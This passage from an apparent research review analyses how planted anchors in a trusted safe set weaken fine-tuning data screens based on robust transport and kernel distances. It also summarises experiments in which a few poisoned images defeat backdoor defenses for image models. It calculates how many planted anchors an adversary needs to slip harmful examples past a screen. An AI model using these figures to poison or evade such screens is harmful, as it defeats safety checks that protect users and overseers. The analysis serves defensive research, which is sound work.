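The protection is limited because genuine subgroups can look planted. A group with a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass can lie as far as $M\varepsilon^{-1/q}$ from everything else without violating the assumption about spread. At that distance, it contributes $M\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$ to $W_1$.

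The trimmed distance nearly achieves this error for ε up to 0.33. Its guarantee has an extra term, which for $p=1$ is up to $3\varepsilon$ times the true distance. That is 6% of the true distance when ε is 2% and 30% when ε is 10%. The factor is 3 because trimming removes a share ε, and up to ε of planted mass may survive on each side.

Under Huber contamination, the trimmed distance is never larger than the distance between the clean distributions, because it is the minimum over all allowed removals, including the one that removes exactly the planted samples. Its errors therefore always make two datasets look more alike than they are, which is the riskier kind of error for a screen that accepts data for resembling a safe set.

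Robust estimation would help the push-pull method less, because cosine distance already limits the effect of a share $\varepsilon$ of bad anchors to $2\varepsilon$. If genuine anchors can point in any direction, a genuine subgroup of the same size pointing opposite the rest also contributes $2\varepsilon$. No estimator can reliably distinguish these two cases, so every estimator is wrong by at least $\varepsilon$ in one of them. For one bad anchor in 50, the best robust method could at best halve the worst-case error, from 0.04 to 0.02, unless the provider knew that genuine anchors never lie that far apart.

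### Thousands of dimensions

For unnormalised embeddings, the spread $M$ grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose that embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each. A typical embedding then lies about 64 from the centre, and two random ones are about 90 apart. When the variance is at most 1 in every direction, Nietert and colleagues show that the best possible error for $W_1$ is of order

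$$\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}=\sqrt{4096\times 0.02}\approx 9.$$

The best possible error for estimating the mean of the same data is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\approx 0.14$ in any dimension. These figures leave out constant factors.

An error of 9 is only a tenth of the distance between two random texts, and that ratio stays the same in any number of dimensions. But a screen may need to detect much smaller differences. If harmful and useful examples had the same spread and their centres were 5 apart, the transport distance between them would be 5. With 2% contamination, a transport comparison could miss this difference, while a robust comparison of means should detect it easily.

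The worst case in the proof shows where the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. The outliers deviate by only about 7 in any one direction, but they do so in all 4,096 directions at once, which puts them about 450 from the centre, and 2% of 450 is 9. A mean only needs to be accurate in one direction at a time, whereas a transport plan has to cover the whole distance.

A provider could therefore compare fewer directions. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) study the largest transport distance between two distributions across all projections onto $k$ dimensions. Their algorithm removes samples that inflate the variance in several directions at once, and contamination contributes an error of order $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$.

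| Dimensions compared | Error at 2% contamination |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 4,096 | 9 |

The guarantee needs on the order of $d\ln d/\varepsilon$ samples, which is about 1.7 million for 4,096 dimensions. If the provider first reduced its embeddings to ten dimensions, it would need about 1,200. A harmful set of 5,000 might be large enough, but a safe set of 50 would not. The provider would also have to choose the ten dimensions without relying on the anchors it suspects.

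With only 50 anchors, sampling causes more error than contamination. The rates that Xu and colleagues give for learning a distribution include a sampling error of order $\sqrt{d}\,n^{-1/d}$. For 50 clean samples in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 64, seven times the error from 2% contamination. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer effective dimensions, so both errors should be smaller in practice.

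### Capping the cost

Mukherjee and colleagues limit the influence of outliers by capping the cost of moving mass between any two points:

$$C^{\lambda}_{ij}=\min\{C_{ij},\,2\lambda\}.$$

"Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport" proves that capping the transport cost between any two points at $2\lambda$ is equivalent to allowing changes to one of the distributions, with a penalty proportional to the mass changed. A share $\varepsilon$ of bad samples can therefore add at most $2\lambda\varepsilon$ to the total transport cost. A provider that uses the Sinkhorn algorithm only has to cap the entries of its cost matrix.

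For a safe set, the cap also usefully limits the influence of distant anchors. If an anchor is further than $2\lambda$ from every fine-tuning example, its mass adds the same amount to the robust Wasserstein distance whichever example it comes from, so in the exact solution the anchor no longer affects which examples get weight. An anchor within $2\lambda$ of some harmful examples still shifts weight towards them.

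The cap has to be higher than the distances between genuine samples but low enough to limit the damage from bad ones. Ma and colleagues offer a way to choose the cap from the data. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest splitting a clean dataset in two, matching the halves, and setting the cap at the 99th percentile of the matched costs. But a provider that suspects its safe set is poisoned has no clean dataset to split. Matching two halves of a 50-anchor set gives only 25 pairs, so the 99th percentile is practically the largest cost, and one distant planted anchor could determine the cap.

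In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, outliers at a moderate distance were the hardest to handle. They drew 1,000 samples in five dimensions, 20% of them from a group with a different centre, and estimated the centre of the other 80%. The table compares their errors with the error that the outliers would cause on average in a plain mean, which is 20% of the distance between the two centres.

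| Distance between centres | Bias of a plain mean | Error with a capped cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The capped cost removed most of the effect of the furthest group of outliers, but less than half the effect of the group at distance 2.2. The outliers at the smallest distance did so little harm that most of the error there was probably ordinary sampling noise.

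A test on handwritten digits had a similar result. The clean set contained 10,000 images of the digits 0 to 4, and the set under inspection contained 8,000 more of those and 2,000 images of 5 to 9. The smoothed version of the method classified 89.7% of the images correctly, more than any of the five other detectors tested, but calling every image clean would have scored 80%. In a breakdown of its mistakes, the method wrongly flagged 118 of the 8,000 clean images and missed 950 of the 2,000 outliers. It missed nines most often, possibly because they look like fours.

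A hard cap can also waste information when the data is clean. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz, 2026) instead uses a cost that grows with the square of the distance for short distances and linearly for long ones. The paper applies this cost to averaging many distributions, and proves that an adversary has to replace about half of them to move the average arbitrarily far. This might suit a provider with safe sets from several independent suppliers, since it would limit any one supplier's influence, but it doesn't identify bad anchors within a single set.

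*When OT meets MoM* (Staerman, Laforgue and colleagues, 2020) changes the dual problem instead. It divides the samples into blocks and replaces each mean in the dual with the median of the block means. If one of 50 anchors is bad, dividing them into five blocks of ten leaves four clean blocks, and the median is normally unaffected. Three bad anchors in different blocks would corrupt a majority of the blocks. Nietert and colleagues point out that when a constant share of randomly drawn samples is bad, the estimate approaches the distance to the contaminated distribution as the dataset grows, because bad samples fall in nearly every block.

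### Wasserstein Filtering

Xu and colleagues (August 2026) use transport to clean a dataset before it is compared with another. Their method, Wasserstein Filtering, discards a fraction α of the samples and keeps the subset farthest from the full contaminated set, because removing the samples that distort the full set most leaves the subset that differs most from it.

Suppose that 49 anchors lie at 0 and one lies at 10. Removing the distant anchor moves the distribution by a transport distance of $0.02\times 10=0.2$. Removing one of the others raises the distant anchor's share from 1/50 to 1/49, which moves the distribution by only 0.004. The method therefore removes the anchor at 10.

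Checking every subset would take too long, so Xu and colleagues offer three approximations. SinkMarg measures how much the distribution changes when each sample is left out on its own. SinkWF learns weights for all the samples together, using smoothed transport. SlicedWF also learns weights for all the samples together, but it uses distances along random lines and needs much less memory.

The guarantee covers only two kinds of bad samples, those so far from the clean data that the best subset excludes them all and those so close that a small movement would blend them in. For data with a variance of 1 in each direction, "close" means within about $\sqrt{d\alpha}$, which is about 9 when the dimension $d$ is 4,096 and the contamination $\alpha$ is 2%. The filter may keep the close samples, since they hardly change the estimated distribution.

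An adversary doesn't have to respect either condition. In the paper's worked example, where the clean data fill a cube with sides of length 1, the proof puts the far outliers at a distance proportional to $n\sqrt{d}$. For 50 samples in 4,096 dimensions, that is on the order of 3,200, whereas embeddings scaled to length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The paper also proves that its error rate is the best possible only when $d$ is at most of order $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha^2))$, or about 50 dimensions at 2% contamination.

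In experiments, the SinkWF filter needed a fairly large share of bad samples to work well. Xu and colleagues hid a small cluster of outliers between two rings of clean points, in a set of 500 points. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random outlier as more suspicious than a random clean sample, so 0.5 is chance. SinkWF scored 0.99 when 15% of the points were outliers and 0.88 when 5% were. Two standard outlier detectors scored below 0.6 at both levels, because they are designed to find isolated or extreme points and these outliers were clustered between the rings.

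Across 14 tables of real data, from medical records to sensor readings, SinkWF averaged 0.76 and SlicedWF 0.77, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for the two standard detectors. On 95,156 network records, of which 0.03% were outliers, SinkWF scored 0.58, while the standard detectors scored 0.90 and 0.93. With so few outliers, normal variation in the clean records affected the transport distance more than the outliers did. SlicedWF had trouble with 300-dimensional molecular data, where 1,000 random lines weren't enough to pick up the relevant differences.

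Xu and colleagues also filtered 70,000 digit images before training an image generator on them. They had blanked out a quarter of each bad image, and they scored the generator with FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). With 15% bad images, filtering improved the score from 21.13 to 4.83. With 5%, SinkWF improved it from 17.23 to 16.17, but SlicedWF worsened it to 20.77.

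The improvement at 15% is hard to interpret because scores varied by almost as much among generators trained on clean or nearly clean data. SlicedWF separated good images from bad almost perfectly at both levels, so the generators that scored 4.83 and 20.77 had both trained on nearly clean data. A third, trained on the full clean dataset, scored 12.45.

### Trimming only the safe set

The standard trimmed distance removes mass from both distributions, which suits two datasets that may both contain errors. In a safety screen, trimming can remove unusual examples from the fine-tuning set, and these are often the ones the screen is meant to catch.

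Suppose the fine-tuning examples are at 0, 1 and 2, the safe anchors are at 1, 2 and 3, and the example at 0 is harmful. The ordinary transport distance between the two sets is 1. If the trimmed distance may remove a third of each set, it drops the harmful example and the safe anchor at 3. The remaining points match exactly, so the trimmed distance is 0 and the harmful example does not affect it.

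Two-sided trimming would also weaken the objective in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*. If the pull term used it with ε at 2%, up to 2% of the total weight could stay on harmful examples without increasing the distance to the safe set.

Nietert and colleagues also define a one-sided version, which they use for image generators because the training data may contain outliers but the generated images don't. Applied here, it trims only the safe set:

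$$W_p^{\varepsilon}(Q\,\|\,P)=\min_{Q'}\ W_p\!\left(\frac{Q'}{1-\varepsilon},\,P\right).$$

In the example, the outlier-robust distance drops the anchor at 3 and compares the anchors at 1 and 2 with all three fine-tuning examples. The result is 1/2, so the harmful example still contributes to the distance.

The restriction to removing mass is important. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2023) studies a stronger adversary, who replaces samples, and uses a distance that lets a share ε of the mass on one side move anywhere for free. The paper proves that this is equivalent to leaving a share ε unmatched on both sides. In the example, the anchor at 3 would move for free to 0, where the harmful example is, and the distance would again be 0.

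A provider can compute the one-sided version with the Sinkhorn algorithm by adapting a technique from the same paper. The provider multiplies the weights of the fine-tuning examples by $1-\varepsilon$, adds a dummy example with weight $\varepsilon$, and sets the transport cost between every anchor and the dummy to zero. The anchors that would otherwise add the most transport cost then send their mass to the dummy.

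### Which anchors trimming removes

One-sided trimming still removes the wrong anchors when the adversary wants to get harmful examples through. With the pull term alone and free weights, each safe anchor takes its mass from the closest fine-tuning example. If the provider trims $t$ of the $N_s$ anchors, the smallest possible distance is

$$\frac{1}{N_s-t}\sum_{j\ \text{kept}}\ \min_i C_{ij},$$

where the trimmed anchors are the $t$ with the greatest distance to their closest example. That would catch an anchor far from everything, such as a document in the wrong format or an embedding from the wrong model. An anchor planted to protect a group of harmful examples lies next to them, so its matching cost is close to zero and it stays.

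The theory of the trimmed distance leads to the same conclusion. Nietert and colleagues prove that the best trimming never has to remove mass that the two distributions share. If a planted anchor coincides with harmful examples whose combined mass is at least as large as its own, all of its mass is shared, so the best trimming never has to remove it.

Trimming can even help the adversary by removing genuine anchors instead of planted ones. In the simplified case with two separate groups and a fine-tuning set that is 10% harmful, an adversary must plant six of the 50 anchors if the provider doesn't trim. If the provider trims five anchors and all five are genuine, five planted anchors are enough, because they make up 11% of the remaining 45, which exceeds the 10% harmful share.

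## How far can bad samples move a kernel comparison, and do robust estimators help?

A few planted anchors can't change the MMD, a kernel distance between datasets, by much if the kernel is bounded. When a share ε of a reference set is planted, its MMD to any other dataset changes by at most 2ε, however extreme the planted anchors are. But one or two planted anchors in 50 can still reverse the decision about an example near the cutoff, and robust estimators help less in these close cases than in clear ones.

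No published screen for fine-tuning data seems to use MMD to compare submissions with a safe set and a harmful set, so the screen in the examples below is hypothetical.

### The limit on the distance

MMD is the distance between the average feature vectors of two datasets. The squared length of an example's feature vector is its similarity to itself, so a kernel that never exceeds 1 gives vectors no longer than 1. Let $\mu_Q$ be the average vector of the clean safe distribution and $\mu_R$ the average vector of the planted anchors. Under Huber contamination, the average moves by

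$$\lVert(1-\varepsilon)\mu_Q+\varepsilon\mu_R-\mu_Q\rVert=\varepsilon\,\lVert\mu_R-\mu_Q\rVert\le 2\varepsilon,$$

because two vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart. The distance from the safe set to a third dataset $P$ can't change by more than the safe set's average has moved. If $Q'$ is the contaminated distribution, then

$$|\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q')-\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)|\le 2\varepsilon .$$

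*Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, 2021) proves this bound and shows that it also holds when an adversary replaces a share ε of the sample after it is drawn.

Many common kernels never give a negative similarity, so two feature vectors are at most a right angle apart, which reduces the largest possible distance between them from 2 to $\sqrt2$. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2024) uses this to derive a smaller limit of $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, or about 1.41ε, so one bad anchor in 50 can move the MMD by at most about 0.028.

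The Wasserstein distance has no such limit when it is computed from ordinary distances between points. Suppose the fine-tuning examples lie at 0, 1 and 2 and the safe anchors at 1, 2 and 3, and an adversary moves the anchor at 3 to −5,000. The Wasserstein distance rises from 1 to about 1,667. With a kernel that equals 1 for identical points and halves with every step of distance, the MMD rises only from 0.44 to 0.47.

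The 2ε limit holds only for bounded kernels. Cosine similarity between embeddings is bounded because it never exceeds 1, but the dot product of unnormalised embeddings can be arbitrarily large. *MONK* (Lerasle, Szabó and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of kernel on pairs of samples with 200 to 2,000 points each, including five extreme outliers per sample. The outliers ruined the ordinary MMD estimate with an unbounded quadratic kernel, but not with a bounded Gaussian kernel.

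### Outliers at ordinary distances

A bounded kernel protects best against anchors that are far from everything else. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier drew 500 samples in ten dimensions, a fifth of them outliers, and estimated the centre of the clean samples by finding the normal distribution with the smallest MMD from the data. When all the outliers were at one point about 32 units from the true centre, the estimate was off by 0.06 per coordinate, compared with 2.00 for a plain mean. When that point was only 3.2 units away, about as far out as a typical clean sample, the estimate was off by 0.36, more than the plain mean's 0.21.

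Anchors planted to protect harmful examples probably wouldn't be unusually far from the genuine ones, so bounding the kernel would do little to reduce their influence.

Even without bad samples, a reference set differs from its source because of sampling error. Sun and Zou (2022), in *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing*, note that the MMD between $N$ samples and their source shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ in any number of dimensions, while the Wasserstein distance may shrink only like $N^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For 50 clean anchors, the average MMD from the source is at most $1/\sqrt{50}\approx 0.14$. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier note that contamination starts to dominate this error only when the number of bad samples exceeds roughly $\sqrt N$, which is about 7 in a set of 50 and 71 in a set of 5,000.

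High-dimensional data can still be harder to classify. When Sun and Zou raised the number of dimensions from 5 to 20 while keeping the difference between two distributions constant by a standard measure, one of their kernel tests made more errors.

### Decisions about single examples

Suppose a screen calculates an example's average similarity $a$ to the safe set and $b$ to the harmful set, and passes the example if $a-b$ is at least 0. This rule is closely related to MMD, because the MMD between an example and a reference set falls as their average similarity rises. If the average similarity among a set's own examples is the same for both reference sets, the screen passes an example when its MMD from the safe set is no larger than its MMD from the harmful set.

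Now suppose an adversary plants anchors in the safe set that are almost identical to a particular harmful example, so that their similarity to it is close to 1. The example's average similarity to the safe set rises from $a$ to $(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon$, and it passes when

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{b-a}{1-a}.$$

If $a=0.10$ and $b=0.30$, the adversary must poison 22% of the safe set, or 12 of 50 anchors. If $b$ is only 0.12, the adversary must poison 2.2%, or 2 of 50. The difference comes from the margin between $a$ and $b$, since the kernel and the sizes of the reference sets are the same in both cases. The breakdown point can't predict this difference, because an MMD with a bounded kernel can't become arbitrarily large.

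The formula assumes that the planted anchors replace average ones. An adversary who can choose which anchors to replace would pick those with no similarity to the example, since removing them does not lower the average. The average then rises to $a+\varepsilon$, so 10 anchors are enough in the first case and one in the second.

Planted anchors have less effect when they are less similar to the example. If their similarity to it is $s$, the required share is $(b-a)/(s-a)$. With $s=0.5$, the adversary needs 25 anchors in the first case and 3 in the second. If $s$ is below $b$, no number of planted anchors is enough. The adversary could also try to lower $b$ by contaminating the harmful set.

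The choice of kernel affects the margin too. Making the halving kernel fall off twice as fast squares every similarity. If every safe anchor had a similarity of 0.10 to the example and every harmful anchor 0.30, these would become 0.01 and 0.09, and the required share would fall from 22% to 8%, or 5 of 50 anchors. But each planted anchor would help fewer other harmful examples, because similarity to it would fade more quickly.

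A provider that monitored only the MMD between whole datasets could easily miss such an attack, because two planted anchors in 50 can move that distance by at most 0.057, well within the ordinary sampling error of the safe set.

### Tests with a tolerance

A provider could also use MMD to accept or reject a whole submission. An ordinary two-sample test rejects when the MMD between two samples is larger than chance would explain. Given enough data, it will reject over any real difference, even one too small to matter. A robust test adds a tolerance and rejects only if the MMD exceeds that tolerance plus an allowance for sampling error.

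Sun and Zou's version starts with every distribution within an MMD of $\theta$ from the reference sample, and treats them all as acceptable. For a kernel between 0 and 1, it rejects a sample of $n$ examples when

$$\mathrm{MMD}>\theta+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\left(1+\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. They prove that the false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ for every distribution within the tolerance. They also prove that the test is asymptotically optimal, in the sense that no test with the same limit on false alarms has a miss rate that falls faster, in the worst case, as $n$ grows.

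For 50 examples at the 5% level, the sampling term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{50}}\,(1+\sqrt{\ln 20})\approx 0.2\times 2.73\approx 0.55 .$$

If 10% of the tested samples are harmful, they can move the MMD by at most $0.1\times\sqrt2\approx 0.14$. The test would therefore almost never detect them, even with a clean reference set and no tolerance for planted anchors.

Screening more examples reduces this term, to about 0.055 for 5,000, but it doesn't remove the sampling error of the 50 anchors. In Sun and Zou's test, $\theta$ has to be large enough to cover that error as well. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier's results imply that, with 95% probability, 50 clean anchors have an MMD from their source of at most

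$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2\ln 20}}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 0.49 .$$

The threshold for screening 5,000 examples against 50 anchors is then about 0.54, compared with about 1.03 for a batch of 50. In the larger submission, harmful examples would still have to make up at least 38% of the data to move the MMD past the threshold, even if they had no similarity to the safe ones.

By the same calculation, a provider would need about 1,600 clean anchors before a 10% harmful share could move the MMD past the threshold. Tolerating 2% planted anchors as well would raise this to about 3,500. Both figures are for harmful examples that differ from the safe ones as much as the kernel allows, so real data would require more anchors.

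The formula has to hold for every possible distribution, so it may make the test look weaker than it is in practice. Liu and Briol describe thresholds of this kind as conservative. They also tried a robust test by Schrab and Kim (2024), which estimates the sampling error by repeatedly shuffling the pooled samples, splitting them and recalculating the MMD. The test adds a tolerance of $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, which is 0.28 for 10% contamination. In experiments with 500 samples from a normal distribution and a varying share of outliers, both MMD tests still rejected less readily than the test that Liu and Briol propose. But their test needs a formula for the density of the clean data, up to a constant, which a provider with 50 examples of a task doesn't have.

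Small reference sets can be enough when two groups are very different. Sun and Zou built tests from five images each of two handwritten digits, and their kernel tests made fewer errors than a robust Wasserstein test when classifying further batches. They chose the tolerance by cross-validation instead of a worst-case formula. But each batch contained only one digit, and classifying such batches is easier than finding a small harmful share in a mostly safe dataset. The reference sets also contained no deliberately planted misleading images.

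### What the tolerance hides

A test that tolerates bad anchors can also miss harmful examples. Allowing for 10% contamination of the safe set requires a tolerance of 0.14, and a 10% harmful share can move the MMD by at most that same amount. So even if the anchors are clean, the test can't reliably detect a harmful share of 10% or less, no matter how many examples the provider collects.

The problem gets worse if harmful and safe text are fairly similar. If the MMD between them is 0.5, a test that tolerates 2% bad anchors can miss a harmful share of up to 5.7%, and one that tolerates 10% can miss up to 28%. Liu and Briol describe this as a general drawback of tests that tolerate a neighbourhood of distributions, since the neighbourhood always includes changes that the user didn't mean to allow. An audit of the anchors could provide an estimate of ε for correcting the MMD, which could justify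 a smaller tolerance.

Sun and Zou also propose a test that compares a dataset with both a safe and a harmful reference set. It takes the difference between the dataset's MMDs from the two sets and compares it with a threshold. With clean references and a threshold of zero, the test classifies a mixture of safe and harmful text as safe until half of it is harmful. The provider would need a much stricter threshold to catch a mixture that is 10% harmful.

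Contaminating the safe set shifts that cutoff only gradually. Suppose the planted anchors come from the same distribution as the harmful set, and ignore sampling error. If the provider sets the threshold to catch a harmful share of 10%, planting a share ε of the safe set raises the smallest share it can catch to $10\%+\varepsilon/2$. In a safe set of 50 anchors, planting one raises it to 11%, and planting five raises it to 15%. But Sun and Zou's guarantee for such a strict threshold requires $\theta$ to be less than a tenth of the MMD between the two reference sets, or 0.14 at most. The sampling error of 50 anchors may be several times that limit.

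### Attacks on the test itself

An adversary can attack a two-sample test by changing either of the samples. To make it accept harmful data, the adversary has to bring the two samples closer together. Suppose that a share $h$ of the fine-tuning set is harmful, that the rest matches the clean safe distribution, and that the planted anchors come from the same distribution as the harmful examples. If $D$ is the MMD between safe and harmful text, the MMD between the fine-tuning set's source and the contaminated safe distribution is

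$$|h-\varepsilon|\,D .$$

If 10% of the fine-tuning set is harmful, planting five of the 50 reference anchors reduces the kernel distance between the fine-tuning and reference distributions to zero. The two distributions are then identical, so no two-sample test could tell them apart, even with unlimited data.

To get useful data rejected, the adversary has to push the samples apart instead. Planting a share ε of the anchors can increase the MMD by at most $1.41\varepsilon$ with a non-negative kernel, so a test with a large enough tolerance would resist this attack, but a test without one might not. Liu and Briol studied a related kernel test that compares data with a known distribution. With the usual kernels, a vanishingly small share of extreme outliers could make this test reject almost every time, as long as the expected number of outliers kept growing with the sample size. The comparison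 this test uses can be unbounded even when the kernel is bounded, and changing the kernel to bound the comparison made the test less sensitive to outliers.

### Median-of-means

Lerasle and colleagues make the estimate itself robust. MMD is also the largest difference in the average value of a function $f$ between two datasets, over all functions of limited size in the space that the kernel defines. Their method, MONK, splits two samples of equal size into $B$ blocks each and replaces the difference in averages with the median of the block differences:

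$$\max_f\ \operatorname{median}_{q=1,\dots,B}\ \big[\operatorname{mean}_{P_q} f-\operatorname{mean}_{Q_q} f\big],$$

where $P_q$ and $Q_q$ are the $q$-th blocks. As with median-of-means for transport distances, each bad point can spoil at most one block, so the provider needs more than twice as many blocks as bad anchors. To allow for 5 bad anchors in 50, it needs at least 11 blocks of 4 or 5 anchors each. The number of blocks can be almost half the number of samples, so the method can tolerate close to 25% contamination.

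Unlike trimming, this doesn't depend on the bad anchors looking unusual. A planted anchor spoils one block whether it sits right beside a harmful example or far from it.

Splitting 50 anchors into 11 blocks makes each block's average less precise, since an average of 4 or 5 anchors has about 3.3 times the sampling error of an average of all 50. Taking the median of the 11 averages recovers most of the lost precision when the anchors are clean. But when five blocks are bad and all err on the high side, the median is the highest of the six clean averages. For normally distributed values, this is about 4.2 standard errors above the true value, where the standard error is that of the full average.

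A provider could apply the same idea to $a$, the average similarity to the safe set. Suppose similarities to clean anchors have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Five near-copies of a harmful example would raise a plain average over 50 anchors by 0.09, and the median of 11 block averages by about 0.06.

How much the median of blocks helps depends on the margin. With $b=0.30$, 12 planted anchors would get an example past a plain average in about 90% of random draws of the clean anchors, but the median of 25 blocks of two would usually stop it. With $b=0.12$, two planted anchors would get the example past a plain average about 88% of the time and past the median of five blocks of ten about half the time. The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is smaller than the sampling error of ten anchors, so even averages over clean blocks don't reliably separate the two values.

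The formal guarantees for MONK don't cover sets this small. The theorem ties the number of blocks to the confidence level, and 95% confidence requires more than 860 blocks and 1,700 samples even with clean data. With 50 samples, the guarantee would hold with only about 8% probability. At 5,000 samples, the error bound can still be as large as 0.96, although the MMD can't exceed 1.41 for a non-negative kernel. The method probably does much better than its worst-case constants suggest, but a provider couldn't rely on the theorem to choose a threshold.

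The experiments don't show much benefit from using MONK with a bounded kernel. With a quadratic kernel, which is unbounded, extreme outliers ruined the ordinary estimate but not MONK's. With a Gaussian kernel, which is bounded, the ordinary estimate was already resistant, and a faster version of MONK was only about as accurate. Lerasle and colleagues placed their outliers at 2,000 and 4,000, while the clean data lay near zero. They didn't test bad points that resembled the clean ones, as planted anchors would.

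Median-of-means can also reject useful examples from small genuine groups. Suppose two of a provider's 50 safe anchors are in Welsh, and a harmless Welsh example has a similarity of 0.8 to each of them and 0.05 to each of the others. Its plain average is 0.08, so it passes if $b$ is 0.07. With five blocks of ten, at least three contain no Welsh anchor, so the median of the block means is 0.05 and the screen rejects the example.

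## What happened when researchers put poisoned samples into trusted sets?

In experiments on image models, one or two poisoned images in a trusted set undid most of the protection from some defenses, in one case in a set of 20,000 images. Another defense still worked fairly well with 125 poisoned images in a set of 2,500. Comparable tests on language-model screening are hard to find, so these experiments are the closest evidence on how a poisoned safe set would affect it.

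Most of these defenses deal with backdoors. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained model then assigns any image with the trigger to that class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class.

### Five defenses with contaminated sets

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) contaminated the trusted sets of five defenses for image classifiers. Frequency Detector screens a dataset for poisoned images, and MNTD tests whether a model contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors from a model, and MW-Net gives mislabelled examples less weight during training.

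The last column of the table shows the result of random guessing for the two detectors and the result with no defense for the others. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Defense | Measure | Bad samples | Clean set | Contaminated set | Chance or no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
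| MNTD | AUROC | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | Attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

Frequency Detector did much worse than chance with one poisoned image in its trusted set, presumably because it learned to treat the trigger as a normal feature of clean images. I-BAU lost about four fifths of its benefit when 0.8% of its set was poisoned, while Neural Cleanse lost a little over half at 3%. Both methods add artificial triggers to some of the trusted images and train the model on them to remove the link between the trigger and the target class. I-BAU adds triggers to fewer images, which Zeng and colleagues suggest makes it easier for a few poisoned images to outweigh them.

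Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a sharp decline with less than 1% contamination, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, repeat that claim for all five defenses. The published figures support it only for I-BAU. Frequency Detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and the other two were tested with more. The experiments report only one contamination level per defense, so they don't show the level at which each began to fail.

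MW-Net is the closest of the five to the methods that select fine-tuning data. It learns weights for the training examples so that a model trained on them does well on the trusted set, which researchers in this area usually call a validation set. SEAL chooses its weights in much the same way. Influence-based selection estimates how much each training example would help or hurt performance on a validation set. There seem to be no direct tests of influence-based selection with a contaminated validation set, so the MW-Net result is the best guide.

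MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit when a fifth of its validation set was mislabelled, but those errors were random. Random errors tend to pull the weights in different directions and partly cancel out. An adversary could choose 20 bad samples that all favoured the same harmful examples, which would probably do more damage.

### What human inspectors missed

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could catch planted samples. They used 16 collections of 1,000 small photographs each. In each collection, 100 images were poisoned, using a different attack for each collection. Forty-eight professional inspectors, three per collection, judged whether each image looked clean and matched its label.

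The inspectors did well when the attack had changed the labels. When it had altered only the images, they missed more than 86% of the poisoned ones. They also wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90% of the poisoned ones.

These error rates determine how much contamination would remain if a provider kept only the images that an inspector had approved.

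| What the attack changed | Poisoned images missed | Poisoned share before inspection | Poisoned share after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 8.3% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 10.8% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Image only | over 86% | 10% | about 9.5% |

Even in the best case, a trusted set of 100 would contain one bad image on average, which was enough to disable Frequency Detector. A set of 1,000 would contain at least ten, more than the eight that nearly disabled I-BAU. A cleaner starting pool would give better results, but inspection would still do almost nothing against attacks that alter only the images.

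Automatic selection sometimes did worse than random selection. Zeng and colleagues tested a method that picked the images closest to an estimated centre of each class. They tried it against Narcissus, an attack that adds a faint trigger to images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. All 100 images the method picked for that class were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have included about ten poisoned images. The method estimated the centre from a model trained on the contaminated data, so the centre may have reflected the trigger. These failures led Zeng and colleagues to develop their own cleaning algorithm, Meta-Sift.

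### One image in 20,000

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the defense most sensitive to poisoned samples in this literature. The method repairs backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training them further on 20,000 labelled photographs, 20 from each of 1,000 classes. For each photograph, it searches for the alterations that most change the model's internal representation, then trains the model to represent the altered and original versions alike. With a clean set, this reduced the success rate of an attack called BadCLIP from 99.94% to 0.82%.

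Wang and colleagues then added images that carried the BadCLIP trigger and the target-class label.

| Poisoned images added | Share of the whole set | Share of the target class | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.82% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 4.8% | 19.03% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 68.68% |
| 5 | 0.025% | 20% | 83.08% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 33% | 87.28% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 50% | 98.80% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 83% | 99.95% |

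One poisoned image did more harm than removing 95% of the clean images, which raised attack success to only 14.62%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so a defender who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the repair had failed.

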